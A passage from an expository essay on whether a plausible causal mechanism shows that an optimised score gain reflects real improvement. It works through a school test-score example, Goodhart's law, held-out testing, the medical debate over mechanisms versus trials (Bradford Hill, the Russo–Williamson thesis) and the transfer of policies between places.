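# Whether a plausible causal mechanism is evidence that an optimised score gain is real

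## What a score gain shows and what a mechanism adds

Schools, drug companies and software teams all try to improve numbers that stand for something else. A reading test score stands for the ability to read, a cholesterol level for the health of the heart, and a result on a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for testing software) for how well a program does the work people want from it. Here the number is called the score, and what it stands for is called the target. A score can improve without the target improving, so people who report a gain usually add an explanation of how their change produced it. The question is how much a credible explanation should raise confidence that the target improved. Doctors and policy researchers have argued over versions of this question for decades. It now also arises for AI research agents, which propose changes, run experiments and keep whatever improves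 a score, with little or no human help.

### One gain, two routes

Suppose a school adopts a new reading programme, and a year later its average test score has risen by 8 points. The pupils do read somewhat better than before, and that improvement is worth 2 points. The other 6 come from practice with the test's question formats. The programme's worksheets look like the test, so pupils have learned to read the questions before the passage, strike out the silly answers and leave nothing blank. The programme therefore reaches the score by two routes:

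- programme → reading ability → score (2 points)
- programme → score (6 points)

The school's 8-point gain is the sum of the 2 points that came through the target and the 6 that went around it. In general, gain = part through the target + part around the target. A gain is real if all of it comes through the target, partly real if only some does, like the school's, and gamed if none does. Gaming in this sense doesn't require anyone to cheat. The teachers may sincerely believe that the worksheets teach reading, but the 6 points still bypass reading.

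Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the same distinction for people who adapt to automated decisions. In their example, an employer filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. An applicant who contributes more has improved if contributing makes people better engineers. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change the employer's prediction but not the applicant's skill. They measure improvement as the average change in the target, and any positive value counts. The school's programme meets that standard, although three quarters of its gain has nothing to do with reading. The education researcher Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, comes closer to working out how much of a gain is real by defining score inflation as a rise in scores without a "commensurate" rise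 in proficiency.

In statistical terms, the sum is a total effect, made up of a direct effect and an indirect one. The school wants the indirect effect, which passes through reading. The two effects can work in opposite directions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots directly while preventing some indirectly, by reducing pregnancies, which also promote clots. Similarly, a reading programme that crowded out actual books could lose 2 points through reading and gain 10 through format practice, for a net gain of 8.

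The effects of the two routes can be added only if the routes don't interact. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, point out that subtracting the direct effect from the total gives a meaningful indirect effect only if there is no such interaction and nothing else confounds the link between the intermediate variable and the outcome. Suppose better reading alone would add 2 points and format practice alone would add 4, but the two together add 8, because elimination tricks work better for pupils who understand the passage. The extra 2 points come from the combination. The split between reading and format practice is 2 and 6 if those points are counted with format practice, or 4 and 4 if they are counted with reading, and both definitions are legitimate. The school's example assumes that the routes don't interact.

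The 2 and the 6 are not necessarily typical, either. In *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025) pooled 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies and found that preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. The size of the effect depended partly on whether test-taking skills were taught, but they found little evidence that it depended on the use of sample questions and practice tests. They also list four explanations from earlier work for why preparation raises scores: familiarity with the test, test-taking tricks, more knowledge of the tested material, and better general abilities. The first two raise scores without improving what the test is meant to measure, while the last raises them by improving it. More knowledge of the tested material may do either, depending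 on how much of the subject the test covers. *Associations of teaching to the test practices with academic achievement*, a study of 1,387 twelfth-grade students, found no direct effect of teaching to the test on their exam results, only indirect effects, partly through lower anxiety. It relied on the students' own reports of how their teachers taught, so it is weak evidence about any particular programme, but it is a reason not to assume that test-focused teaching always inflates scores.

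### What a randomised trial leaves open

A good trial would not, by itself, distinguish between the two routes. If researchers randomly assigned half of a large group of schools to the programme and found an 8-point difference, they would know that the programme caused the difference, but not how much of it came from better reading.

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, treat each measured outcome as a multiple of a hidden outcome plus an error. The missing step, reading an effect on the measure as an effect on the hidden outcome, requires researchers to assume that the treatment does not influence the error. In terms of the two routes, no arrow can run straight from programme to score. The school's 6 points violate that assumption, and randomisation does not fix the problem. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent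 factor* (2020) contrasts the same two pictures, one in which a treatment acts on an underlying trait and one in which it acts on the questionnaire items themselves. According to that paper, researchers tend to check that the items are statistically related and then presume that the causal effects run through the underlying trait.

### Chance, selection and leaked answers

Scores also rise without better reading or format practice, most simply by chance. Pupils have good and bad days, and a test samples only a few of the things they might know, so an average can move by some points from one year to the next.

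Picking the best of many attempts makes chance far more misleading. Suppose the school had tried 20 programmes, all useless, and each trial's result carried an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single programme chosen beforehand would on average show no gain. The best of the 20 would on average show a gain of about 5.6 points, which would look impressive to anyone who saw only that result. The gain is this large because the highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.

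This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency (2019)* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and suggests that this looks like the easiest form to correct, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount the winner's score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* models a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. The damage is mild if the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, then among the very highest scores a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal.

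Leaked answers are the third way. Koretz imagines an employer who tests applicants' vocabulary with 40 well-chosen words, and a meddler who stops every applicant on the way in and teaches them those 40 words. Scores shoot up and the employer learns nothing about anyone's vocabulary. There was no fault in the test, and the applicants really do know the 40 words. What has gone is the link between those words and all the others. (A leak is a route around the target, like format practice, but it works only for particular questions.)

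The usual protection against all three is a held-out test, an evaluation on data that played no part in producing or selecting the change. A lucky result will probably not repeat on fresh questions with fresh pupils. The winner of the 20 useless programmes will average a gain of zero on the new test. Knowing 40 leaked words doesn't help with 40 new ones. The protection lasts only while the data stay out of the process. If the school compares several versions of the programme on its held-out test and keeps the best, that test has become part of the selection.

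The gain from format practice survives all this. If the school's pupils take a new test with new passages and questions in the old formats, they will score 8 points higher again. Koretz's example of coaching is the process of elimination, which helps only on multiple-choice questions and so will also help on a new multiple-choice paper. The same is true of what Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, calls reallocation, in which teachers move time from topics the test covers little or not at all to topics it emphasises. A new paper written to the same specification will emphasise the same topics.

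Hao and colleagues cite a 1984 review by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns, in which practice on a test identical to the final one raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations and practice on an alternate form raised them by 0.23. The gain was a little over half as large when the questions were different. But much of the remaining 0.23 could still come from familiarity with the type of test, and we can't tell how much from this comparison. To investigate this, education researchers use audit tests or, as in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, audit items placed inside the main test.

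A score can rise without any improvement in the target and still become more accurate. Koretz mentions young children who are using a machine-scored answer sheet for the first time. Spending a few minutes showing them how to fill in the bubbles removes an obstacle that had nothing to do with what they knew. Their new scores are higher and estimate their knowledge better, even though that knowledge hasn't changed. A school would still be wrong to report the rise as a gain in knowledge.

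### What counts as a mechanism

A gain can hold up on a held-out test without the test showing how the gain was produced. An account of the mechanism might fill that gap. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, analysed mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Many other definitions followed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that most of the field now accepts, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, the parts include the drug and an enzyme. The drug blocks the enzyme, so the body makes less cholesterol and takes up more of what is already there.

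A mechanism claim is a statement about a mechanism in the world, and it may be false. The school might claim that its pupils read aloud in pairs, that reading aloud made them more fluent, and that fluent readers have more attention left for the meaning of a passage. People who hear this can be asking for any of three different things, and they often accept one in place of another.

Plausibility is the least demanding. The claim about fluency fits what most people already believe about reading, and someone could have written it before the programme began or without visiting the school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "how-possibly" account, which describes how parts might be organised to produce a phenomenon, from an account of how they actually do. Parkkinen (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, calls descriptions of mechanisms without supporting research "just-so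 stories". As an example of how little plausibility may be worth, Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding punctuality makes employees less productive, although the opposite sounds right.

Evidence that the steps occur requires more, such as listening to the pupils read and timing them. If they read 90 words a minute before the programme and 100 after it, and comparable pupils elsewhere stayed at 90, then one step of the claimed mechanism has happened. In medicine, sources of such evidence include laboratory experiments, imaging, autopsies and animal studies.

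Even good evidence for every step of a mechanism does not show that the mechanism accounts for the whole gain. Parkkinen requires that a mechanism be able to explain the size of an observed effect, so, among other things, it must operate in enough of the people studied. Suppose an extra 10 words a minute is usually worth about 2 points on this test. Then the fluency account is true, the school has evidence for it, and 6 of the 8 points remain unexplained. Crediting fluency with the whole gain is an easy mistake when the gain is partly real, because what the school says about fluency is true. The school could look for the other 6 points by breaking the total down by question. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression (2024)* describes models that estimate a treatment's effect on each item of a scale and test whether features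 of the items explain the differences. If the school's gain came mostly from questions in the practised formats, fluency would be a poor explanation of it.

### Whether the gain is real and whether the explanation is correct

Either answer to one of these questions is compatible with either answer to the other. The four cases below use variants of the school example in which the gain is wholly real or wholly gamed.

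| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Reading aloud made pupils better readers, and the school credits reading aloud. | An extra half-hour of reading a day made pupils better readers, and the school credits its new workbooks. |
| Unreal gain | Pupils learned the question formats, and the school reports that format practice raised the score. | Pupils learned the question formats, and the school credits reading aloud. |

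A school with a real gain and the wrong explanation has helped its pupils, but it will give other schools bad advice. If it credits the workbooks when the extra half-hour caused the gain, a school that copies only the workbooks will gain nothing. A correct explanation of an unreal gain is also useful, because it shows people that the gain isn't real.

If an intervention raised the score by improving the target, at least part of the gain is real, so evidence for that mechanism is also evidence that the gain is real. Refuting the mechanism is much weaker evidence against the gain, because the target may have improved for another reason. For example, the pupils may read better even if the workbooks did nothing.

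### When nobody can measure the target

If a skilled examiner could test how well every pupil understood an unfamiliar book, the school could settle whether reading had improved without any theory of how. The mechanism would still matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether the programme would work elsewhere. Many targets cannot be checked this directly. Fu and Green's examples include corruption and press freedom, which researchers can measure only through imperfect indicators. Other targets are measurable in principle but too late to help, such as whether a drug taken at fifty prevents a death at eighty.

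If reading ability were like that, a school where all 8 points came through reading and one where all 8 came through format practice would show the same gain on the original test, on a fresh test in the same formats and in a randomised trial. Additional measures would help only if some of them avoided the practised formats. Fu and Green recommend collecting several measures, partly because disagreement among the resulting estimates can expose a bad assumption. But scores on three reading tests that all used the practised formats could each rise by 8 points, and the estimates would then agree even if reading had not improved.

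When the target can't be measured, knowing how each school raised its scores may be the only way to tell the two apart, which is the best reason to ask for a mechanism. But a false mechanism is also hardest to catch in this situation. The school that taught only formats can give the explanation about fluency as easily as the other school can, and may believe it. How much the explanation should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely they would be to hear it if the gain were real than if it were not (the likelihood ratio). That is difficult to estimate without measurements of reading to check past explanations against.

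## The dispute over mechanisms and correlations in medicine

Doctors can often check an explanation against the outcomes they care about by counting who recovered and who died. They and philosophers of medicine still disagree about how much weight to give a mechanism compared with trial results.

In 1965 the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave a lecture on how to decide whether something associated with a disease also causes it. He proposed judging the association from nine viewpoints: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order of events, whether more exposure brings more disease, plausibility, coherence, experiment, and analogy with known causes. He treated none as essential.

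Hill considered a causal hypothesis plausible if biology offered some way for the suspected cause to work. He thought plausibility helpful but said it could not be demanded, because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He cited a nineteenth-century essayist whose example of an absurd inference was a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and blamed vermin from the bodies of the sick, although lice do carry typhus. Coherence is a weaker condition, met when a causal reading of the data does not seriously conflict with what is generally known about the disease. Hill added that laboratory evidence could greatly strengthen a causal hypothesis, but that its absence could not cancel what epidemiologists had observed in people.

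### Why evidence-based medicine ranked mechanisms last

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that spread in the 1990s, asked doctors to state their evidence and grade it by explicit rules. These rules usually form a hierarchy, and *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) reproduces several. In GRADE, a system that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has advocated, evidence from a randomised trial starts as high quality, evidence from an observational study as low, and anything else as very low. Observational evidence can move up, for example by one grade if the exposed group's risk is more than double the other group's, and by two if it is more than five times as high. All the listed reasons for moving up concern statistical associations, so they do little to raise the grade of a laboratory finding. In 2011 the Oxford Centre for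 Evidence-Based Medicine put "mechanism-based reasoning" on the last of its five levels.

The main reason for this ranking is confounding. If doctors give a new drug mostly to their fitter patients, those patients will do better whether or not the drug works. Random allocation tends to spread fitness and every other cause of recovery evenly between the groups, including causes nobody has thought of. An argument from mechanisms has no comparable protection against what its author has overlooked.

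Such arguments have also done harm. Parkkinen recounts the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which was based on the idea that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable cot deaths. Doctors also gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, hoping to prevent sudden death, but the drugs increased mortality.

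Another reason was practical. Trials resemble one another, so a reviewer can learn a short list of questions and apply it to most of them, such as whether the researchers randomised and whether they analysed patients in the groups they were assigned to. The methods for studying mechanisms are too varied for a short list to cover. Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, point out that biologists have studied a single protein with computer simulations, mass spectrometry and gene knockouts, among other methods.

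### What the Russo–Williamson thesis requires

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing that the supposed cause and effect are suitably correlated and that a mechanism links them. The mechanism must explain instances of the effect in terms of the cause and be able to account for the correlation.

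Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, spells out the terms. Let A be the supposed cause, B the effect and C the potential confounders. A and B are suitably correlated if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C)

Among people who are alike in C, knowing whether someone had A changes the probability of B. This must be true of the whole population, not just the sample studied. To "establish" a claim means meeting the standard for using it as evidence in later arguments, which requires high confidence that it is true and that further research won't overturn it. A doctor may reasonably need much less confidence to take a precaution that has little downside.

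The word "normally" allows for two kinds of exception. First, some causes don't change the probability of their effects. An unstable atom may reach its ground state through either of two intermediate states. Whichever one it passes through causes it to reach the ground state, but its chance of getting there is the same either way. Second, some causes are absences. If a failure to treat a patient causes a blood clot, there was no event from which a mechanism could start.

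The thesis requires people to show that a mechanism exists, but they don't need to know how it works. Learning the details is one way to show that it exists.

Whether a score gain meets both conditions depends on what B stands for. A reading programme that only drills pupils in question formats meets them if B is the test score, since the programme raises scores and there is a mechanism by which it does so. It fails them if B is the ability to read. The thesis therefore protects against gaming only if people apply it to what the score is meant to measure.

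### The arguments for requiring both

Williamson lists thirteen possible explanations for a correlation between A and B, and only one of them is that A causes B. B might cause A, or a confounder might cause both. Researchers might treat or measure the two groups differently. The sample might be too small, or the researchers might have measured so many outcomes that one of them was bound to correlate with A (he calls this fishing). Two things can also rise together over the years for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Other correlations hold because two terms mean the same thing, as with "consumption" and "phthisis", which are both names for tuberculosis.

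Evidence of mechanism can help eliminate several of these rival explanations. It can show which way causation runs, which variables are worth controlling for, and whether patients are likely to behave differently once they know their treatment. Williamson's example is an assessment of mobile phones by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). The largest study found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it, but the evidence for any mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, the agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and it neither established causation nor ruled it out.

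This argument shows that a correlation isn't enough, but it doesn't quite show that a mechanism must be added. Researchers can deal with chance by running a larger study, and with fishing for results by naming a single outcome in advance, without learning how the cause works. Evidence of mechanism is one of several ways to rule out rival explanations, and it is most valuable where the others are unavailable.

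Defenders of the thesis also point out that trials depend on mechanisms more than the hierarchies suggest. Researchers use what they know about mechanisms to choose a dose, an outcome to measure and the patients to recruit. Random allocation can leave chance imbalances between the groups in any trial of finite size, and patients who guess which treatment they are on can introduce a further difference.

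In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek trial of prayer for patients who had been in hospital in Israel with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, years after the patients had recovered or died, someone said a short prayer for a randomly chosen group of them. The trial found a correlation between the prayer and the length of their stay in hospital. Hardly anyone would conclude from these statistics that the prayer worked, because there is no mechanism known to current science by which it could have. Williamson argues that an evidence hierarchy with trials at the top cannot justify this reaction. The example is persuasive, but the mechanism evidence here counts against an effect, and it doesn't follow that a mechanism which merely seems possible should count heavily in favour of one.

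The remaining argument concerns new patients, because a trial shows what happened to the people in it and doctors need to know what will happen to others. ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure by acting on a hormone system that starts with an enzyme called renin. Parkkinen and colleagues cite good evidence that patients of African or Caribbean origin tend to have low renin activity, which leaves the drugs less to act on. Subgroup analyses of a large trial also suggested that the drugs work less well in these patients, and guidelines recommended calcium channel blockers for them instead. Pérez-González and Rocca (2022) note in *Evidence of Biological Mechanisms and Health Predictions* that many authors make the same argument about predictions for an individual patient. For example, the HIV drug abacavir caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of users, and at first doctors couldn't tell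 who was at risk. Researchers noticed that similar reactions to other drugs involved particular immune molecules, which led them to a gene variant. Screening patients for this variant has greatly reduced the number of reactions.

### Trials can be evidence of a mechanism

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two distinctions. The first is between *methods*, such as a trial that measures A and B in many people and a laboratory experiment on the steps between them. The second is between the *things the evidence supports*, a correlation or a mechanism. Either method can support either conclusion, though it is easy to assume that trials support only correlations and laboratory experiments only mechanisms. The thesis requires evidence for both conclusions but doesn't require both methods.

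Trials can support the existence of a mechanism by ruling out other explanations. Suppose several large, well-run trials agree and find a strong correlation between A and B, the researchers have ruled out fishing, time trends and overlaps of meaning, and nothing else known about biology counts against a causal link. The remaining explanations are that A causes B or that B causes A, and either would involve a mechanism. If A came first, A is the cause. This satisfies the thesis even though nobody has learned anything about the mechanism's steps. Williamson thinks such cases are very rare in practice.

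Laboratory and engineering knowledge can also support a correlation. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to oxygenate their blood, so a machine does it outside the body in a treatment called ECMO. Early observational studies suggested that ECMO raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died. Williamson, following the philosopher John Worrall, argues that the trials were unnecessary because the known mechanism and the large difference in survival were together enough to establish that ECMO caused the improvement.

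The evidence from human studies of aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, hardly changed between two IARC assessments and was rated "limited" in both. In the first, in 2002, the agency could not establish that the acid itself caused cancer. Some years later it could, because the evidence of how the acid acts had become strong.

A stronger view is that either sort of evidence can be enough alone. Trials alone are sometimes enough, if they are good enough to imply a mechanism. It is harder to find a case where a mechanism alone was enough. Nobody has run a proper trial of parachutes, but people have seen what happens to those who fall with and without one, so the evidence for parachutes isn't only mechanistic. In the ECMO and aristolochic acid cases, too, there were some observations of patients for the mechanism to explain.

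### Discoveries made without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex Broadbent objects that researchers can solidly confirm a causal claim well before anyone knows the mechanism. His main example is smoking. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether an inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and concluded that the evidence better fitted smoking being a cause. It then suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, adds that doctors accepted aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease without knowing how they worked.

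Defenders of the thesis can reply that good comparative studies can show that a mechanism exists even when its details are unknown. But if they say this about smoking, the thesis forbids much less than it seemed to, and Broadbent could accept it and go on inferring causes exactly as before. The remaining practical disagreement is whether reviewers should look for and grade laboratory evidence as seriously as they do trials.

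Donald Gillies, one of the thesis's defenders, prefers a weaker version in which researchers must establish the correlation, but the mechanism need only be plausible. He argues that the evidence on smoking met this standard in 1976, when Richard Doll and Richard Peto published twenty years of observations on British doctors. A mechanism was plausible because cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, some of them were likely to reach the lungs, and experiments had shown that certain chemicals can start tumours. But no one had confirmed the particular mechanism linking cigarettes to lung cancer.

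Both versions have problems. Defenders of the original version must either deny that researchers had established the danger of smoking by the time most people think they had, or claim that epidemiology alone had shown that a mechanism existed. The weaker version conflicts with one of the original reasons for the thesis. Russo and Williamson held that causal claims in medicine are meant to explain, and that explaining an illness means pointing to a mechanism that really exists. If so, "smoking causes lung cancer" implies that there is a mechanism, and establishing the claim also establishes that the mechanism exists, not just that it is plausible.

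The two versions can be reconciled if the weaker one describes what people need before they accept a causal claim and the original describes what follows once they have accepted it. Someone who has examined many emeralds may come to know that all emeralds are green. It then follows that an emerald still in the ground is green, although the examined ones didn't guarantee it. Similarly, a correlation and a plausible mechanism may be enough for researchers to come to know that smoking causes cancer, and once they know this, they also know that some mechanism exists.

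Likewise, someone who infers from a reported gain that a mechanism must exist can't then cite that mechanism as evidence for the gain. Only what they know about the mechanism independently of the gain can help show that the gain is real. Gillies asks that background knowledge confirm the mechanism, because plausible stories are easy to invent. The philosopher Daniel Steel has argued that in the social sciences people can almost always propose a plausible mechanism, so being able to propose one can't separate true claims from false ones.

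### When a chain of reasoning is good enough

Howick and the doctors Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson accept reasoning from mechanisms under strict conditions. The reasoning must connect the treatment to an outcome that matters to patients through a chain with no missing links, and the reasoner must know the net effect of all the relevant mechanisms.

An example that Parkkinen and colleagues use for another purpose shows why the net effect matters. Radiotherapy shrinks large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the airway, and a smaller goitre should make breathing easier. But radiotherapy might also scar the throat. If the smaller goitre raised airflow by 15 points and the scarring lowered it by 20, the patient would breathe worse even though every step in the original mechanism was real.

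These conditions would have ruled out the advice about babies, since nobody had worked out the net effect of sleeping face down. They would also rule out most other arguments from mechanisms, because biologists rarely know every mechanism that affects an outcome. Parkkinen replies that the notorious failures involved little more than a psychologically compelling story, and that explicit scrutiny of the evidence would have exposed them. That is probably true of several, but it is easy to say now that we know which stories were wrong.

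Dalcetrapib is a harder case for this reply, because there was arguably good evidence for its mechanism and the prediction was still wrong. The drug was expected to prevent heart disease by improving the balance of cholesterol in the blood, but a randomised trial found no significant effect on the risk. Researchers later identified one genetic subgroup that seemed to benefit and another that seemed to be harmed. This explanation of the result was post hoc, so it needed its own test.

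Both sides can accept a division of labour between trials and knowledge of mechanisms. A trial measures the net effect, so it includes the effects of opposing mechanisms that a chain of reasoning leaves out. Knowledge of mechanisms helps to identify confounders that a weak study has missed. Parkkinen and colleagues compare the combination to reinforced concrete, where concrete resists compression and steel resists tension.

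### How the handbook grades a mechanism

Their handbook gives a procedure for applying the thesis. Reviewers first state the population, the treatment or exposure, and the outcome. They then write down specific hypotheses about the mechanism, turn the doubtful steps into questions, and search the literature for answers, recording which studies they excluded and why.

Reviewers then judge the studies by asking whether scientists understand the method and its usual errors, whether the researchers guarded against those errors, and whether the result is stable. A finding carries more weight if independent methods produce it and if it appears in many settings, and less if similar studies conflict. Reviewers also look for gaps in the causal chain and for mechanisms that might cancel the effect.

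The handbook rates the quality of the evidence separately from the status of the claim. Quality ranges from high to very low, depending on how likely further research is to change people's confidence in the claim. The claim gets one of seven grades: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out. For example, someone who is 75% confident in a claim may know that a forthcoming study will move them to either 50% or 100%. Their confidence is then too unstable for them to call the claim established, however promising it looks.

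Reviewers then combine what clinical studies suggest about the existence of a mechanism with what studies of its steps suggest. These are some of the results:

| Grade from clinical studies | Steps established | Steps speculative | Steps ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Established | Established | Speculative |
| Arguable | Established | Arguable | Ruled out |
| Speculative | Established | Speculative | Ruled out |

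When the steps in the proposed mechanism are speculative, the combined grade is the same as the grade from the clinical studies alone.

Finally, the causal claim receives the *lower* of the correlation's grade and the mechanism's grade. If the correlation is arguable and reviewers have provisionally ruled out any mechanism, they provisionally rule out the causal claim. The rule gives a sensible answer for the prayer trial. Even if the trial were good enough to earn the top grade, the absence of any possible mechanism would keep the causal claim at speculative or below.

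The claim that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans illustrates the procedure. Benzo[a]pyrene forms when organic material burns incompletely, and it is present in tobacco smoke and industrial pollution. People exposed to it have more lung cancer, but many of them smoke, and tobacco smoke contains many other substances. In its most recent evaluation, IARC had no epidemiological data that could settle the question, so the claim is speculative on the basis of human studies alone.

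Reviewers described two possible mechanisms. The body might convert the compound into products that bind to DNA, or oxidise it into a reactive form that also binds to DNA. Either could damage DNA at places where cancers are known to start. Experiments had shown that the compound causes tumours in eight animal species, and there was good evidence for both mechanisms, so the causal claim was established *for animals*.

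Under the handbook's rules, even a large number of excellent animal experiments show nothing about humans without evidence that the mechanisms are similar. For benzo[a]pyrene, that evidence existed. The compound acted in the same way on human cells in the laboratory, and researchers had found the same kind of DNA damage in humans. Because both causation in animals and similarity to humans were established, the handbook's table raises the claim about humans from speculative to established. IARC likewise classed benzo[a]pyrene as carcinogenic to humans. If the similarity had been only provisionally established, the claim would have risen at most to arguable.

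The grades still depend on judgement, as the handbook says. It calls its appraisal tools beta versions, which its own team had tried out. The benzo[a]pyrene verdict is convincing mainly because it is based on many experiments on several species and on human cells.

### When the same party supplies the result and the mechanism

In these examples, the assessors judged evidence that other people had produced. IARC's panel did not choose which effects of benzo[a]pyrene to publish. A school that reports a gain, by contrast, may have run the programme, chosen which result to report and written the explanation. The writers in this dispute mostly did not consider that situation, although the philosopher Bennett Holman has criticised such theories for leaving out the influence of industry.

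The handbook guards against selection in the literature. It calls for experts to check that reviewers have not cherry-picked studies, and it suggests showing a committee the list of mechanism hypotheses before anyone gathers the evidence. IARC goes further and compares each suspected carcinogen with ten characteristics that known carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. A list drawn up in advance makes it harder to invent a mechanism that fits the result. But none of these checks reveals an attempt that its author never reported.

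Unreported attempts weaken both halves of the thesis. Williamson allows trials to establish a mechanism only if fishing has been ruled out, and an outsider who sees only the best result from a school's 20 useless programmes can't rule it out. Selection also weakens the evidence from a plausible mechanism. If the school could write a credible explanation for 18 of the 20 programmes, and chance alone decides which one scores highest, that programme will have a credible explanation nine times in ten.

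Evidence for the steps can have the same problem. If the school checks ten intermediate measures, such as reading speed or time spent on homework, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to improve when nothing has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The school can then build its explanation around that measure, and it would have a correlation, a plausible mechanism and apparent evidence for one of the steps even if reading had not improved.

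An assessor who knew about all 20 programmes and all ten measures could allow for this, but one who saw only the winning programme and the measure that improved could follow the handbook's procedure and still grade the claim too highly.

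## Mechanism evidence in public policy and in scores used as targets

In public policy, people mostly study a success because they want to repeat it elsewhere. An assessor who knew about every failed attempt and was sure that a gain was real would still have to decide whether other schools, families or hospitals could expect the same gain. Knowing how the gain came about helps with that decision. It can also show how much of the gain was real, and researchers have used it this way to study test scores and hospital statistics that carried rewards or penalties.

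### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Hardie and Cartwright's *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012) summarises the argument of their book *Evidence-Based Policy*. A randomised trial can establish that a policy worked *there*, for the people in the trial. The claim that it will work *here* is a different one, and the trial doesn't provide a way to infer it from the first.

One of their cases is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It gave mothers in poor families food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it for their badly nourished children. Nutrition improved. Bangladesh then introduced the same programme, but nutrition did not improve there. Hardie and Cartwright's explanation is that in Tamil Nadu the mother decides who gets the food, while in Bangladesh her mother-in-law does. The mother-in-law had not attended the lessons, and she might give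 the food to her own sons.

Cartwright's work on trials includes an equation that makes the point precisely. In simplified form, a child's nutrition is

y = a + b·x + w

where x is 1 if the family gets the programme and 0 if it doesn't, a is a constant, and w stands for everything else that affects the child's nutrition. The effect of the programme on a particular family is b, which depends on what Hardie and Cartwright call support factors (or helping factors), the other conditions that the programme needs in order to work. A randomised trial estimates the *average* of b among the families in it. Suppose the programme adds 2 kilograms to a child's weight if the mother controls the food, and nothing if she doesn't. A trial will find a gain of 1.8 kilograms in a region where 90% of mothers control the food and 0.2 kilograms where 10% do. Both results are correct, and neither one predicts the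 other.

To use the first region's result in the second, a planner needs to know what causal role the programme played and which support factors it relied on. Hardie and Cartwright suggest two ways of finding out. In a "vertical search", the planner looks for a more general description of what the policy did. "Give food and lessons to the mother" describes what happened in Tamil Nadu, but "give food and lessons to whoever controls the food" would also have worked in Bangladesh. In a "horizontal search", the planner looks for the support factors. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but the policy failed in California, which introduced it quickly and on a large scale. Schools there had to hire less experienced or less well-trained teachers, and they took rooms from other activities that had helped pupils to read.

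The mechanism also affects how to carry out a policy. If cameras in car parks reduce theft by deterring thieves, they should be easy to see. If they work by helping the police catch thieves in the act, they should be hidden, and there must be enough police nearby to make an arrest.

These explanations are persuasive, but people came up with them after the policies had failed. Hardie and Cartwright remark that the explanation for California is simple with hindsight. The mother-in-law explanation needs evidence. If it is right, the programme should have done worse in families where the mother lived with her mother-in-law. Howard White and Edoardo Masset, who evaluated the Bangladeshi programme for the World Bank, found lower participation among these women. But they also found that the programme missed many malnourished children, and that mothers often didn't apply what they had learned. The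 mother-in-law's role was probably one of several causes of the failure.

Looking for the missing support factor beforehand is more useful. Hardie and Cartwright recommend a "premortem", in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask how it happened. *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) aims to provide a fuller guide to predicting whether a policy will work in a given place than existing schemes such as the US What Works Clearinghouse.

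### The extrapolator's circle

Both kinds of search require information about the new place, and it isn't obvious how much. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from one population to another, people need to know that the mechanism is similar enough in both. But if they know how it works in the new population, they may also know what the policy would do there without needing the original study. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes Steel's observation that the problem would disappear if the two populations were perfectly homogeneous, but they almost certainly differ in ways that affect the causal relationship.

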